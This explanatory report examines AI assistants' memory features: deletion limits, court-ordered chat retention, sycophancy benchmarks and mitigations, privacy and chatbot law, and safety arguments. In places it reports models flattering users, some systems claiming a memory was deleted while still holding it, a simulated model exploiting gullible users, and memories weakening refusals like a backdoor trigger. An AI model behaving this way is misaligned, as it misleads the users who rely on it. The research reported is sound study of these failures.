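Whether users have agreed to this is in dispute. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about the privacy of their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A month earlier, in another privacy case, OpenAI had argued that it informs users in its terms and privacy policy that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). The person who told Cox about working with the prompts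 doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows several other parties to receive information about a user. If Hanne's employer provides her ChatGPT account, its administrators can read her chats. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about a serious safety concern. OpenAI may also give data to the authorities to comply with the law, to prevent harm, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

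### Why a fact is hard to delete

Suppose Hanne wants ChatGPT to forget her divorce. She mentioned it in one sentence, but several copies of that information may now exist. The table draws on OpenAI's privacy policy and its help pages on memory.

| Where the fact may be | What Hanne can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A saved memory | Delete it in the settings | A log of the deleted memory, for up to 30 days |
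| The original chat, or an archived one | Delete each chat that mentions it | A copy for up to 30 days, or longer for legal or security reasons |
| The memory summary | Correct it and delete the fact's other sources | The old version, until the summary updates |
| An uploaded file or a connected app | Delete the file or disconnect the app | The original, such as a lawyer's email in her inbox |
| Training data and models trained on it | Opt out of future training | De-identified text that OpenAI has already separated from her account |

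The information in the last row is the hardest to erase. The company can find a saved memory in a database and delete it. Training instead makes small changes to billions of numbers, none of which stands for Hanne's divorce, so there is no entry to delete. The model may never be able to repeat a remark that appeared only once in its training data, but outsiders have no simple way to check. Loomba and Leong also contrast searchable records with the opaque contents of a trained model. The problem arises only if the company uses the chats for training.

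Some controls do less than a user might expect. OpenAI explains that switching memory off does not delete what ChatGPT has already saved. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT avoid a detail but doesn't erase it, according to a guide on longform.social. AI Toolbox notes that the available settings can also vary by subscription, region and device.

Deleting a memory may not work as promised. Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's brief on personalisation, reports that some systems the team tested deleted a memory on request. Other systems' replies suggested that the memory was gone, but further questioning showed that they still had the information and were only avoiding it. The brief doesn't include this result, so a reader who could not reproduce it with ChatGPT asked to see the transcript.

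What the team saw has at least two innocent explanations. The software may have deleted the memory while the same fact remained in an old chat that the model could still search. Or the model may have described its own memory incorrectly, since models often change a correct answer when a user presses them. A tester would need to see the text the model received to tell which happened. The report is a good reason to check whether a deletion has worked, but it doesn't establish that any company secretly keeps deleted memories.

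xAI, the maker of the assistant Grok, has avoided making the promise at all. Bogen found that its general instructions tell Grok never to confirm that it has changed or forgotten a memory. This prevents false assurances, but it also leaves users without an answer.

### Deleted chats that a court wanted kept

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. It removes temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, on the same schedule. But a US court suspended these rules for several months in 2025.

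The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to preserve chats that might serve as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. One aim was to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, but the court refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

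The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to many businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also covered private chats (Willison, 2025), so it affected even people who had chosen the most cautious setting.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it would still store some user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team can access it. The agreement excludes chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If Hanne lived in the US and deleted her chat about the divorce in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept a copy long after the usual 30 days.

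Courts can also demand chats that nobody has deleted. Sam Altman acknowledged in July 2025 that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce a user's most sensitive conversations, and called this "very screwed up" (Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*). People often use ChatGPT as they might use a therapist or a lawyer, but their chats don't automatically have the legal protection that conversations with those professionals usually have.

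In the copyright case, the news publishers first asked for 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. It submitted them in December 2025, according to the Ukrainian-language news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had removed so much from the logs that the court found them unusable. In July 2026 they asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting conversations and concealing its ability to search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate how removing more personal detail from chats to protect users may make the chats less useful as evidence.

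## Which design measures reduce the risks, and at what cost?

Developers can change what an assistant stores about a user, which memories reach the model and how the model may use them. In tests from 2026, several such changes made models less sycophantic or kept memories out of unrelated answers. The strictest changes also stopped models from using memories that would have helped. The most promising results came from notes that kept the assistant's corrections, and from having the model determine what each memory could properly support. Users can also limit what an assistant stores, but this does more to protect their privacy than to reduce sycophancy.

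### Withholding the profile

The simplest measure is to leave the user's profile out of the context when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this but didn't build it. In their experiment, models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points less often without a profile than with a matching one just before the question, which indicates how much the measure could achieve.

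The software would have to recognise such questions before the model answers them. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 questions contain a claim that needs correcting, and that the software catches all 20 but also removes the profile from 5% of the other 980. On these invented figures, it would prevent one or two sycophantic answers and remove the profile from 49 ordinary questions. Most of those 49 answers would be no worse, but one might be a recipe for Hanne that contains peanuts, because the model could not see the profile.

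A milder version leaves the memories in place and tells the model when to ignore them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several such instructions on PersistBench. The strictest told models to ignore memories unless a correct answer required them. Another, which software wrote by repeatedly revising an instruction in response to failed answers, told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. It was among the best compromises between safety and usefulness on the five models tested.

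*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* repeated the test on seven models, most of them not used in the earlier test, and compared the instructions with two other measures. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Measure | Brought in memories from an unrelated part of life | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Strict instruction | 28.1% | 31.6% |
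| Instruction optimised by software | 56.2% | 19.4% |
| Memories grouped by area of life | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Grouped memories and strict instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Filter that keeps only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

The strict instruction halved the first kind of failure but raised the second by about 8 points. The optimised instruction helped models use their memories but, on average, didn't reduce their use of unrelated ones. Developers therefore can't assume that wording tuned on one set of models will work on another.

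### Filtering memories for relevance

A filter compares the question with each memory and passes on only the memories that seem related. The usual method converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity step by step. At the strictest setting, the average failure rate fell from 50% to 0% for unrelated memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so a filter this strict is little different from switching memory off.

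They also had a second model choose the memories. This had a much smaller downside, with failures to use helpful memories rising from 19% to 27%. It reduced the use of unrelated memories from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of failures. Its 1,700 questions test whether an assistant mentions personal details for no reason, sides with the user against the facts, or gives much the same personalised answer to different questions. GPT-4o mini scored 83 out of 100 without memory and between 40 and 56 with it, depending on the memory system. This comparison favours the assistant without memory, which can hardly mention personal details it doesn't have. That advantage doesn't apply to questions containing a false fact, but memory still lowered the model's score on them from 81 to between 38 and 44.

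The team then tested five ways of processing memories before the model answers. Three had the model judge whether each memory was relevant, and two condensed the memories. With GPT-4o mini, the most effective methods improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20%, but some of them lowered the score on a separate test of recall by up to 8.5%. The methods that left recall intact improved the OP-Bench score by 6.7% at most. None of the methods brought the OP-Bench score close to what the model achieved without memory.

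One reason is that a memory can be relevant to a question but not useful for answering it. Suppose Hanne is helping her niece with a school project on how peanuts grow. A filter would rate the note about her allergy as highly relevant, though it isn't needed for the answer. OP-Bench includes such questions, and the memory systems readily retrieved the misleading memories.

Even true and relevant memories can make a model's answers worse. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions for which every memory was both true and relevant. Models answered 96% correctly without the memories and 77.3% with them, and every answer that changed from right to wrong matched the content of the memory. Removing false or irrelevant memories therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent such errors. The results don't show how often these errors happen in ordinary use, because the questions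 came from tests designed to catch models out, and the percentages suggest there were only about 75 of them.

In *Recalling Too Well*, researchers trained small models to predict which notes would make a model abandon a correct answer. In most tests, the small models scored below 70% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, and the researchers concluded that training a filter was not worth pursuing.

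### Keeping work, health and other matters apart

In *MIT Technology Review*, Bogen and Joshi proposed that assistants keep separate memories for different purposes. This follows from contextual integrity, since a fact that Hanne shared for one purpose would not be used for another.

The grouped memories in the table are a weak version of the idea. A model sorted each memory under a heading such as health, employment or finance, and could add its own headings. The assistant still received every memory, but grouped by heading. This reduced the use of unrelated memories in all seven models, by 8.8 points on average. Models also became slightly better at using helpful ones. Sorting the memories for 500 test cases cost between $0.35 and $6.11, depending on the model.

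Grouping memories under headings barely reduced sycophancy, from 96.5% to about 95%. A belief about work is just as likely to distort an answer about work when it is filed under the right heading. The test cases also had at most 16 memories each, while a long-standing user may have hundreds, some of which will belong under several headings.

A stricter design would withhold the other groups altogether, as Claude's separate project memories do. That should protect privacy better, because a model can't reveal information it never receives. But Hanne's question about the office picnic is about work, and her allergy would be filed under health, so the assistant might suggest satay. Developers could make an exception for safety information, but they would have to decide which other facts to exempt.

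### Keeping the correction in the notes

Mem0's notes increased sycophancy partly because they kept the user's mistakes and lost the assistant's objections. *Recalling Too Well* tested three remedies using GPT-5.2:

- a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions
- relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would also take notes on them
- replacing the notes with a prose summary of what both sides had said

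| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Correct answers on a recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Notes with a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary removed more than two-thirds of the sycophancy on moral questions without harming recall. The model still did better with the entire conversation (6.1%), but that is impractical for months of chats. In a separate test, summary length made no consistent difference, so a summary's omissions seem to matter more than its length.

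Neither of the more effective remedies is ready for use in a product. Relabelling the messages often produced notes that attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. For example, a note might say Hanne believes both that freezing kills salmonella and that it doesn't. The summaries couldn't be updated, so contradictions would build up as a user's circumstances changed. The researchers tried the remedies only on Mem0. They recommend notes that record who said what, but haven't yet tested them.

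Dropping the user's opinions from memory altogether would also remove those that could correct the model's mistakes. When the simulated user was right and the model was initially wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the correct answer on about 87% of moral questions and 38% of science questions. The moral figure is based on few cases because the models seldom got those questions wrong.

### Adapting the tone but not the substance

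Ning and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist whose assistant remembers their profession. If the cardiologist asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant should use technical language and skip the basics. If they prefer treatment A for a patient whose test results favour treatment B, their profession is no reason to recommend A. In both cases, the assistant's memory of their profession should affect the wording of its answer but not the conclusion.

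The MemAdapter method tries to enforce this in three steps. A model first lists different tasks in which a memory might come up, and notes what the memory could and couldn't support in each. It then writes instructions for using the memory in the current question. Finally, it drafts an answer and checks that each main point rests on a suitable source.

The researchers compared MemAdapter with four other measures on PersistBench, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table averages their results over five memory systems.

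| Measure | Sycophancy failures | Brought in unrelated memories | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Instruction against sycophancy | 72.0% | 34.7% | 3.4% |
| Self-ReCheck, a relevance filter | 77.1% | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| MemGate, another filter | 78.4% | 35.2% | 3.2% |
| Memories grouped by area of life | 76.7% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| MemAdapter | 54.1% | 29.7% | 3.6% |

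MemAdapter was the only measure that reduced sycophancy by more than 8 points. It still failed on more than half of PersistBench's cases, though these are unusually difficult. Self-ReCheck, which Ning and colleagues credit to an OP-Bench paper, was better at keeping out unrelated memories.

Grouping didn't help with unrelated memories here, unlike in the earlier study. The headings may have had less effect because the memory systems had already selected which memories to pass on.

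MemAdapter's extra steps take time and computing power, although a developer could complete the first one before the user asks anything. The steps can also make the assistant less personal. On a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose by 3 to 40 points with all five memory systems. But on the questions that called for personalisation, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points with three of the systems and rose slightly with the other two.

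Training a model to change its tone can also change the substance of its answers. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors. A developer who lets users choose a friendlier tone would need to check that the substance of the answers stays the same.

### Should Hanne leave her job?

Suppose Hanne asks her assistant whether she should leave her job, and it has these memories:

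```
1. The user is divorced and lives on one income.
2. The user has savings for about four months.
3. The user feels undervalued by their manager.
4. The user tends to look for reassurance before making decisions.
5. The user is allergic to peanuts.
```

The answers in the table are invented, but they illustrate how the context could change the advice.

| What the model receives | What it might answer | Main weakness |
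|---|---|---|
| All five memories | "You've felt undervalued for a long time. Trust your instincts. Your savings give you room to make a change." | Takes her side against a manager it has never heard from |
| Memories 1 and 2 | "With one income and four months of savings, I'd look for another job before resigning. What would make you want to stay?" | Doesn't know why she wants to leave |
| No memories | "That depends on your savings, your other options and what is wrong with the job. Can you tell me more?" | Hanne has to explain everything again |

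The middle answer is probably the most useful first reply, but an ordinary filter might not produce it. Memory 3 is the only one about her job, so a filter based on similarity would probably rank it first and could discard the one about her savings. Deleting memory 3 isn't clearly right either, since feeling undervalued is a good reason to consider leaving.

MemAdapter's approach would keep most of the memories but limit how the assistant uses each one. The assistant would take her income and savings into account and ignore her allergy. It would treat her opinion of her manager as one side of the story. Her need for reassurance might lead it to use gentler wording or suggest waiting until morning, but not to judge resigning a better idea.

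Hanne could also ask the question twice, once with memory on and once with it off. If the assistant advises her to resign only when memory is on, she can ask which facts about her justify the difference.

### What users can control

The main assistants let users see and edit at least some of what the assistant stores, switch memory off, or start a temporary chat. Joshi argues that memory is a good place to give people control because it is easier to understand than training data or a model's internal workings. Users can look at what an assistant remembers and decide whether they are happy with it. These controls don't make an assistant less useful unless someone uses them, and then the user chooses what to give up.

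User controls work only if people use them, and there are few public figures on how many do. Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, quotes a Futurism report on Dash and colleagues' study, which inferred that users had "little overt control" because ChatGPT had created nearly all of the memories unasked. That doesn't quite follow, since users can delete memories they never requested. But they have to know the memories exist, and Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, points out that the process isn't always transparent to them. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) lists questions to ask ChatGPT and Gemini, though an assistant's account of its memory can be incomplete.

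Defaults matter most for people who never open the settings. Gemini doesn't draw on a user's email until the user switches the connection on, and Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory unless the user chooses otherwise. These opt-ins protect people who haven't thought about the choice, but some of them will miss out on a feature they would have liked. An opt-out gives them the feature without that protection.

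Even a careful user may not spot the memories that cause sycophancy. If Hanne finds an entry in her notes that she freezes raw chicken to kill salmonella, she will probably leave it alone, because it accurately describes what she does. Telling the assistant that she was wrong would help much more, but this only helps people who have already changed their minds. In *Recalling Too Well*, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0's notes was 42.1% when the user had resisted the assistant's criticism and 6.9% when the user had accepted it.

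### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should behave. Under the much expanded version of February 2025, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question, offer honest criticism instead of empty praise, and correct false statements politely. According to OpenAI, the default style should also be warm and empathetic, and users can adapt it. A revision in October 2025 added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

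Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to avoid sycophancy and not to foster reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. The test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse the reliance. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so the model can write it for them. This test leaves more to the model's judgement than a fixed rule would, and it may be hard to apply to a lonely user who says they welcome the reliance.

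In its announcement of Personal Intelligence, Google says Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if the user asks. Anthropic's default is stricter because it limits what Claude stores, while Google's rule limits what Gemini does with data it can already access.

Published rules let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI's rule against empty praise was about two months old when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

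## What does the law already require?

European law closely regulates what an assistant may store about its user, but few European or US rules cover whether the assistant should agree with that user. The strictest rules on flattery protect children in New York and California, and they had not yet taken effect as of early December 2026. Adults rely mainly on general consumer law, and US states have only begun to test in court how far it applies to agreeable chatbots.

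### Privacy: rights over notes and guesses

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, whether the person typed it or software inferred it. Hanne's allergy and the entry about her need for reassurance are personal data, and the company needs a legal basis for holding either. Its contract with her may provide that basis for ordinary notes. The law forbids processing data about health, religion and a few other sensitive subjects unless a listed exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is explicit consent.

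An assistant can fall under the stricter rules for sensitive data without asking anything sensitive. *Personalised AI*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a tutoring system that can infer a pupil's religious or philosophical views from its lessons. The developer then needs a separate justification under the UK's version of the GDPR. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that data count as sensitive even if they reveal someone's sexual orientation only indirectly.

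Once a company holds the data, the user has several rights:

- Access: Hanne can ask for a copy, as Dash and colleagues' volunteers did, and it should include conclusions about her.
- Correction: the company must keep the data accurate. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, after which the assistant concludes that the allergy has gone.
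- Erasure: she can have data deleted if, for example, she withdraws the consent on which the company relied. There are exceptions, such as legal claims.
- Portability: she can take the data she "provided" to a rival in a machine-readable form. That covers her messages but probably not the assistant's conclusions, so part of the switching cost remains.

These rights are hard to honour if a company doesn't know where its copies are. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. According to NAVEX's *A Closer Look at Spain's Agentic AI and Data Protection Guidance*, the guidance advises organisations to catalogue an agent's short-term and long-term memory so that they can search, erase or restrict its contents, and to set strict retention periods. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates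 what a regulator would probably look for.

European users have often had to wait for memory features. When ChatGPT began drawing on all past conversations in April 2025, OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users*). Paying users there got the feature later, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users*. The June 2026 version also launched without those countries. The main reason is probably that they all have the GDPR or a similar law. The law seems to have only delayed the 2025 feature, since it did eventually arrive. It is harder to tell whether the law also changed the design, although OpenAI says that the sources its memory can use depend on the user's region.

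### Manipulation: a ban with a high threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, intentionally or not, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

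Under the European Commission's guidelines, the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Factors in judging it include its severity, its cumulative effects, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms count as lawful persuasion. But a system that targets people in low-income areas with ads for predatory financial products is prohibited, according to Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI*. The guidelines aren't binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the Court of Justice has the final say.

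An ad-funded assistant would seldom meet this test. ChatGPT's ads are ordinary advertising if they work as OpenAI describes. The covert sales chatbot in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's experiment comes closer because it concealed its aim, but each shopper could lose only the price of an e-book. The same pitch for a high-interest loan, aimed at people already in debt, could well meet the test.

It is easier to show that a flattering assistant caused harm than that its developer used a purposeful technique. Some delusional spirals have ended in severe psychological harm, but a developer could reply that the flattery was a by-product of training. That defence would be weaker if the company knew its model was flattering people in crisis and kept the behaviour because those people used the assistant more.

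The list of vulnerabilities is also narrow. It omits loneliness, grief and a need for reassurance. It also omits gullibility and dependence on a chatbot, both of which the model in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to exploit. Someone with either trait may, however, also be old, disabled or poor.

General consumer law has a lower threshold than Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to change a consumer's purchasing decision, even if it causes no significant harm. A shopping assistant that hid its sponsors would probably break this directive before it broke Article 5.

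### Sycophancy and dependence: mostly rules for children

The first US laws on companion chatbots dealt with suicide and with users mistaking software for a person. More recent ones also restrict flattery and memory.

| Law | In force from | Whom it protects | Memory | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users | No limit | No rule |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | No limit | No rule |
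| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions | Banned |
| California, Adam's Law | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 | Companies must take reasonable measures against excessive praise |

The older New York and California laws both require companies to have a way to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, and to notify users that they are talking to AI, though California's general notice applies only where a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the AI is human. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), anyone injured by a violation can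 sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

It is unclear whether these laws cover general assistants. California's definition requires a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, and it excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argues that a business assistant could still qualify if people can also use it for companionship. Under New York's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, a companion retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A memory feature meets the first condition, so adding one brings an ordinary assistant closer to New York's definition.

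New York's governor signed the state's second law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). This law clearly can apply to general assistants, because it covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, apart from some narrow tools. *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors without defining either word. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation.

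The law also forbids an assistant to use anything a minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule has no exception for safety. If a 15-year-old mentions a peanut allergy on Monday, the assistant is apparently not allowed to consider it when suggesting dinner on Wednesday. California's Adam's Law does exempt information needed to keep the child safe.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that adults get the child's version until the company has established their age. Ticking a box to say they are adults won't be enough. The law is meant partly to limit what assistants do with personal information, but it will lead companies to collect some more of it to check ages. Companies must delete this information straight after the check and offer a method that either avoids government identification or preserves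 anonymity.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law, as published in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving praise "disproportionate to the context". Companies may not use personal information from a child's chats to target ads, and they must undergo independent audits. The rule on praise wouldn't cover a chatbot that calmly agrees with a child's false belief, and most of the sycophancy experiments measured this kind of agreement.

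OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, calling for an approach that would not in effect ban the technology for children (California Legislature, *AB 1064*).

By September 2026, 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws, nine of them due to take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users. Most also require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, but only for minors. Five states' definitions cover any bot that simulates human conversation. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so federal policy could still disrupt these laws.

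### Regulators and lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The FTC has since confirmed a wider investigation into risks to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and others (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

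State officials have addressed sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025)). They argued that sycophantic and delusional outputs are "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine a user's choices, and may break existing state laws on defective products and on warning customers of risks (Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025)). They asked the companies to commit to a list of safeguards by 16 January 2026. Companies do not have to accept the officials' reading of the law unless a court agrees with it.

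Eight states made a similar argument in court on 14 October 2026, when each sued OpenAI separately under its own consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and use it more, and that the company misled users about the risks (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

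These cases matter for personalisation because consumer law protects adults too and doesn't depend on whether a product counts as a companion. But the states have to prove that OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly, not just that ChatGPT is agreeable.

### An assistant that infers depression

Suppose that Hanne, an adult, starts writing to her assistant at three in the morning, asks for meals that take no effort and cancels two trips. The background process adds an entry to her profile:

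```
The user is probably depressed. Confidence: high.
```

She has never mentioned depression. When she next asks whether to leave her job, the assistant takes the entry into account.

| What the assistant does | If Hanne lives in the EU | If Hanne lives in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Infers depression and stores it | Health data, so the company needs explicit consent or another listed exception | Depends on the state: Washington generally requires consent unless she requested a service that needs the data, while California mostly lets her object afterwards |
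| Gets it wrong | She can have the entry corrected | She can have it corrected in California and some other states |
| Gives her gentler or more cautious advice | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Uses her low mood to sell her an expensive supplement | Data protection and consumer law apply, and Article 5 might | Consumer law applies if the pitch is deceptive or unfair |
| Fails to respond when she mentions suicide | No rule specific to chatbots | New York, California and Hawaii require a protocol if the assistant falls under their companion laws |

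In Europe, turning on a general memory setting may not count as explicit consent to health inferences. Loomba and Leong note that California law expressly treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. But the state's right to deletion covers information collected from the consumer, so Hanne may find it easier to correct the entry than to delete it.

Article 5's ban on exploiting disability extends to mental impairments, so it could apply to the supplement. The guidelines, as quoted by EPR, a European network of services for disabled people, aim to protect disabled people from "harmful undue influence". But the Act is aimed at long-term impairments, so a few weeks of poor mental health might not count, and the harm would still have to be significant.

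If Hanne were 17 and lived in New York, the assistant's use of the entry would probably be unlawful from January 2027, although a company could argue that it had inferred her depression rather than "acquired" it from her. The same rule would also seem to stop the assistant from considering that she had mentioned suicide the week before.

The rules described here do not cover all of this case. While writing an answer, a model can infer from Hanne's old chats about sleep and food that she is depressed, without ever storing a diagnosis. Data protection law still applies in principle, but there is no record of the inference for her to see, correct or erase.

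The advice is also largely unregulated. The GDPR restricts automated decisions with serious effects, but here Hanne makes the decision. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, not from what someone writes. Whether medical device law applies depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. State laws on mental health chatbots mostly cover products designed for therapy or presented as providing it, as Tobey and colleagues explain.

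None of these rules requires the assistant to disagree with an adult, either. If Hanne's profile suggests she needs comforting, and the assistant therefore tells her that her manager is surely to blame, that breaks no rule unless the company has misled her about the product or the harm is serious enough for another law to apply. The eight suits against OpenAI may establish when an agreeable design becomes unlawful, but they challenge how ChatGPT treats its users in general. Even a clear ruling could leave open whether a company must prevent a profile from making its assistant more agreeable.

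## What are the safety arguments for limiting personalisation?

The law lets companies decide most of what an assistant remembers about an adult and how it uses that information. The five main arguments for tighter limits concern testing, unequal knowledge, changes in what users want, competition and how long stored data lasts. Together they make a good case for banning a few uses of memory and for more cautious defaults, but not for banning memory itself.

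### Testing a model without its user

1. Testers usually examine a model without any user's personal data.
2. That data can change the model's answers, sometimes for the worse.
3. Companies should not release a feature whose risks they haven't tested.
4. Therefore, companies should limit personalisation until they have tested models and personal data together.

Bogen argues for the first two points, and the third makes them a reason to limit personalisation. The second point has good support beyond the sycophancy experiments. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models requests they should refuse, with and without three harmless memories from an invented user's earlier chats. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 14.5% of the time without memories and 24.5% to 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. Across all five models, the increase ranged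 from about 4 to 22 percentage points.

The memories seem to have made dangerous requests look innocent. In one example, notes about hiking made such a request look like a question about campfires. When the researchers added more chats on one theme, such as money troubles, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on a matching subject. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the effect.

Williams and colleagues compare this kind of problem to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A tester with a blank account would never set it off.

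Testers can add memories, as Guo and colleagues did. OpenAI has gone further by replaying real conversations through a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the company counts the model's bad responses to predict how often they will occur after launch, then compares the prediction with what happens. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method generally outperformed traditional tests.

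OpenAI's evaluation has two weaknesses as a test of personalisation. OpenAI first removed identifying information, which may have included details that would have changed an answer. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, so the public has to rely on the company's own results.

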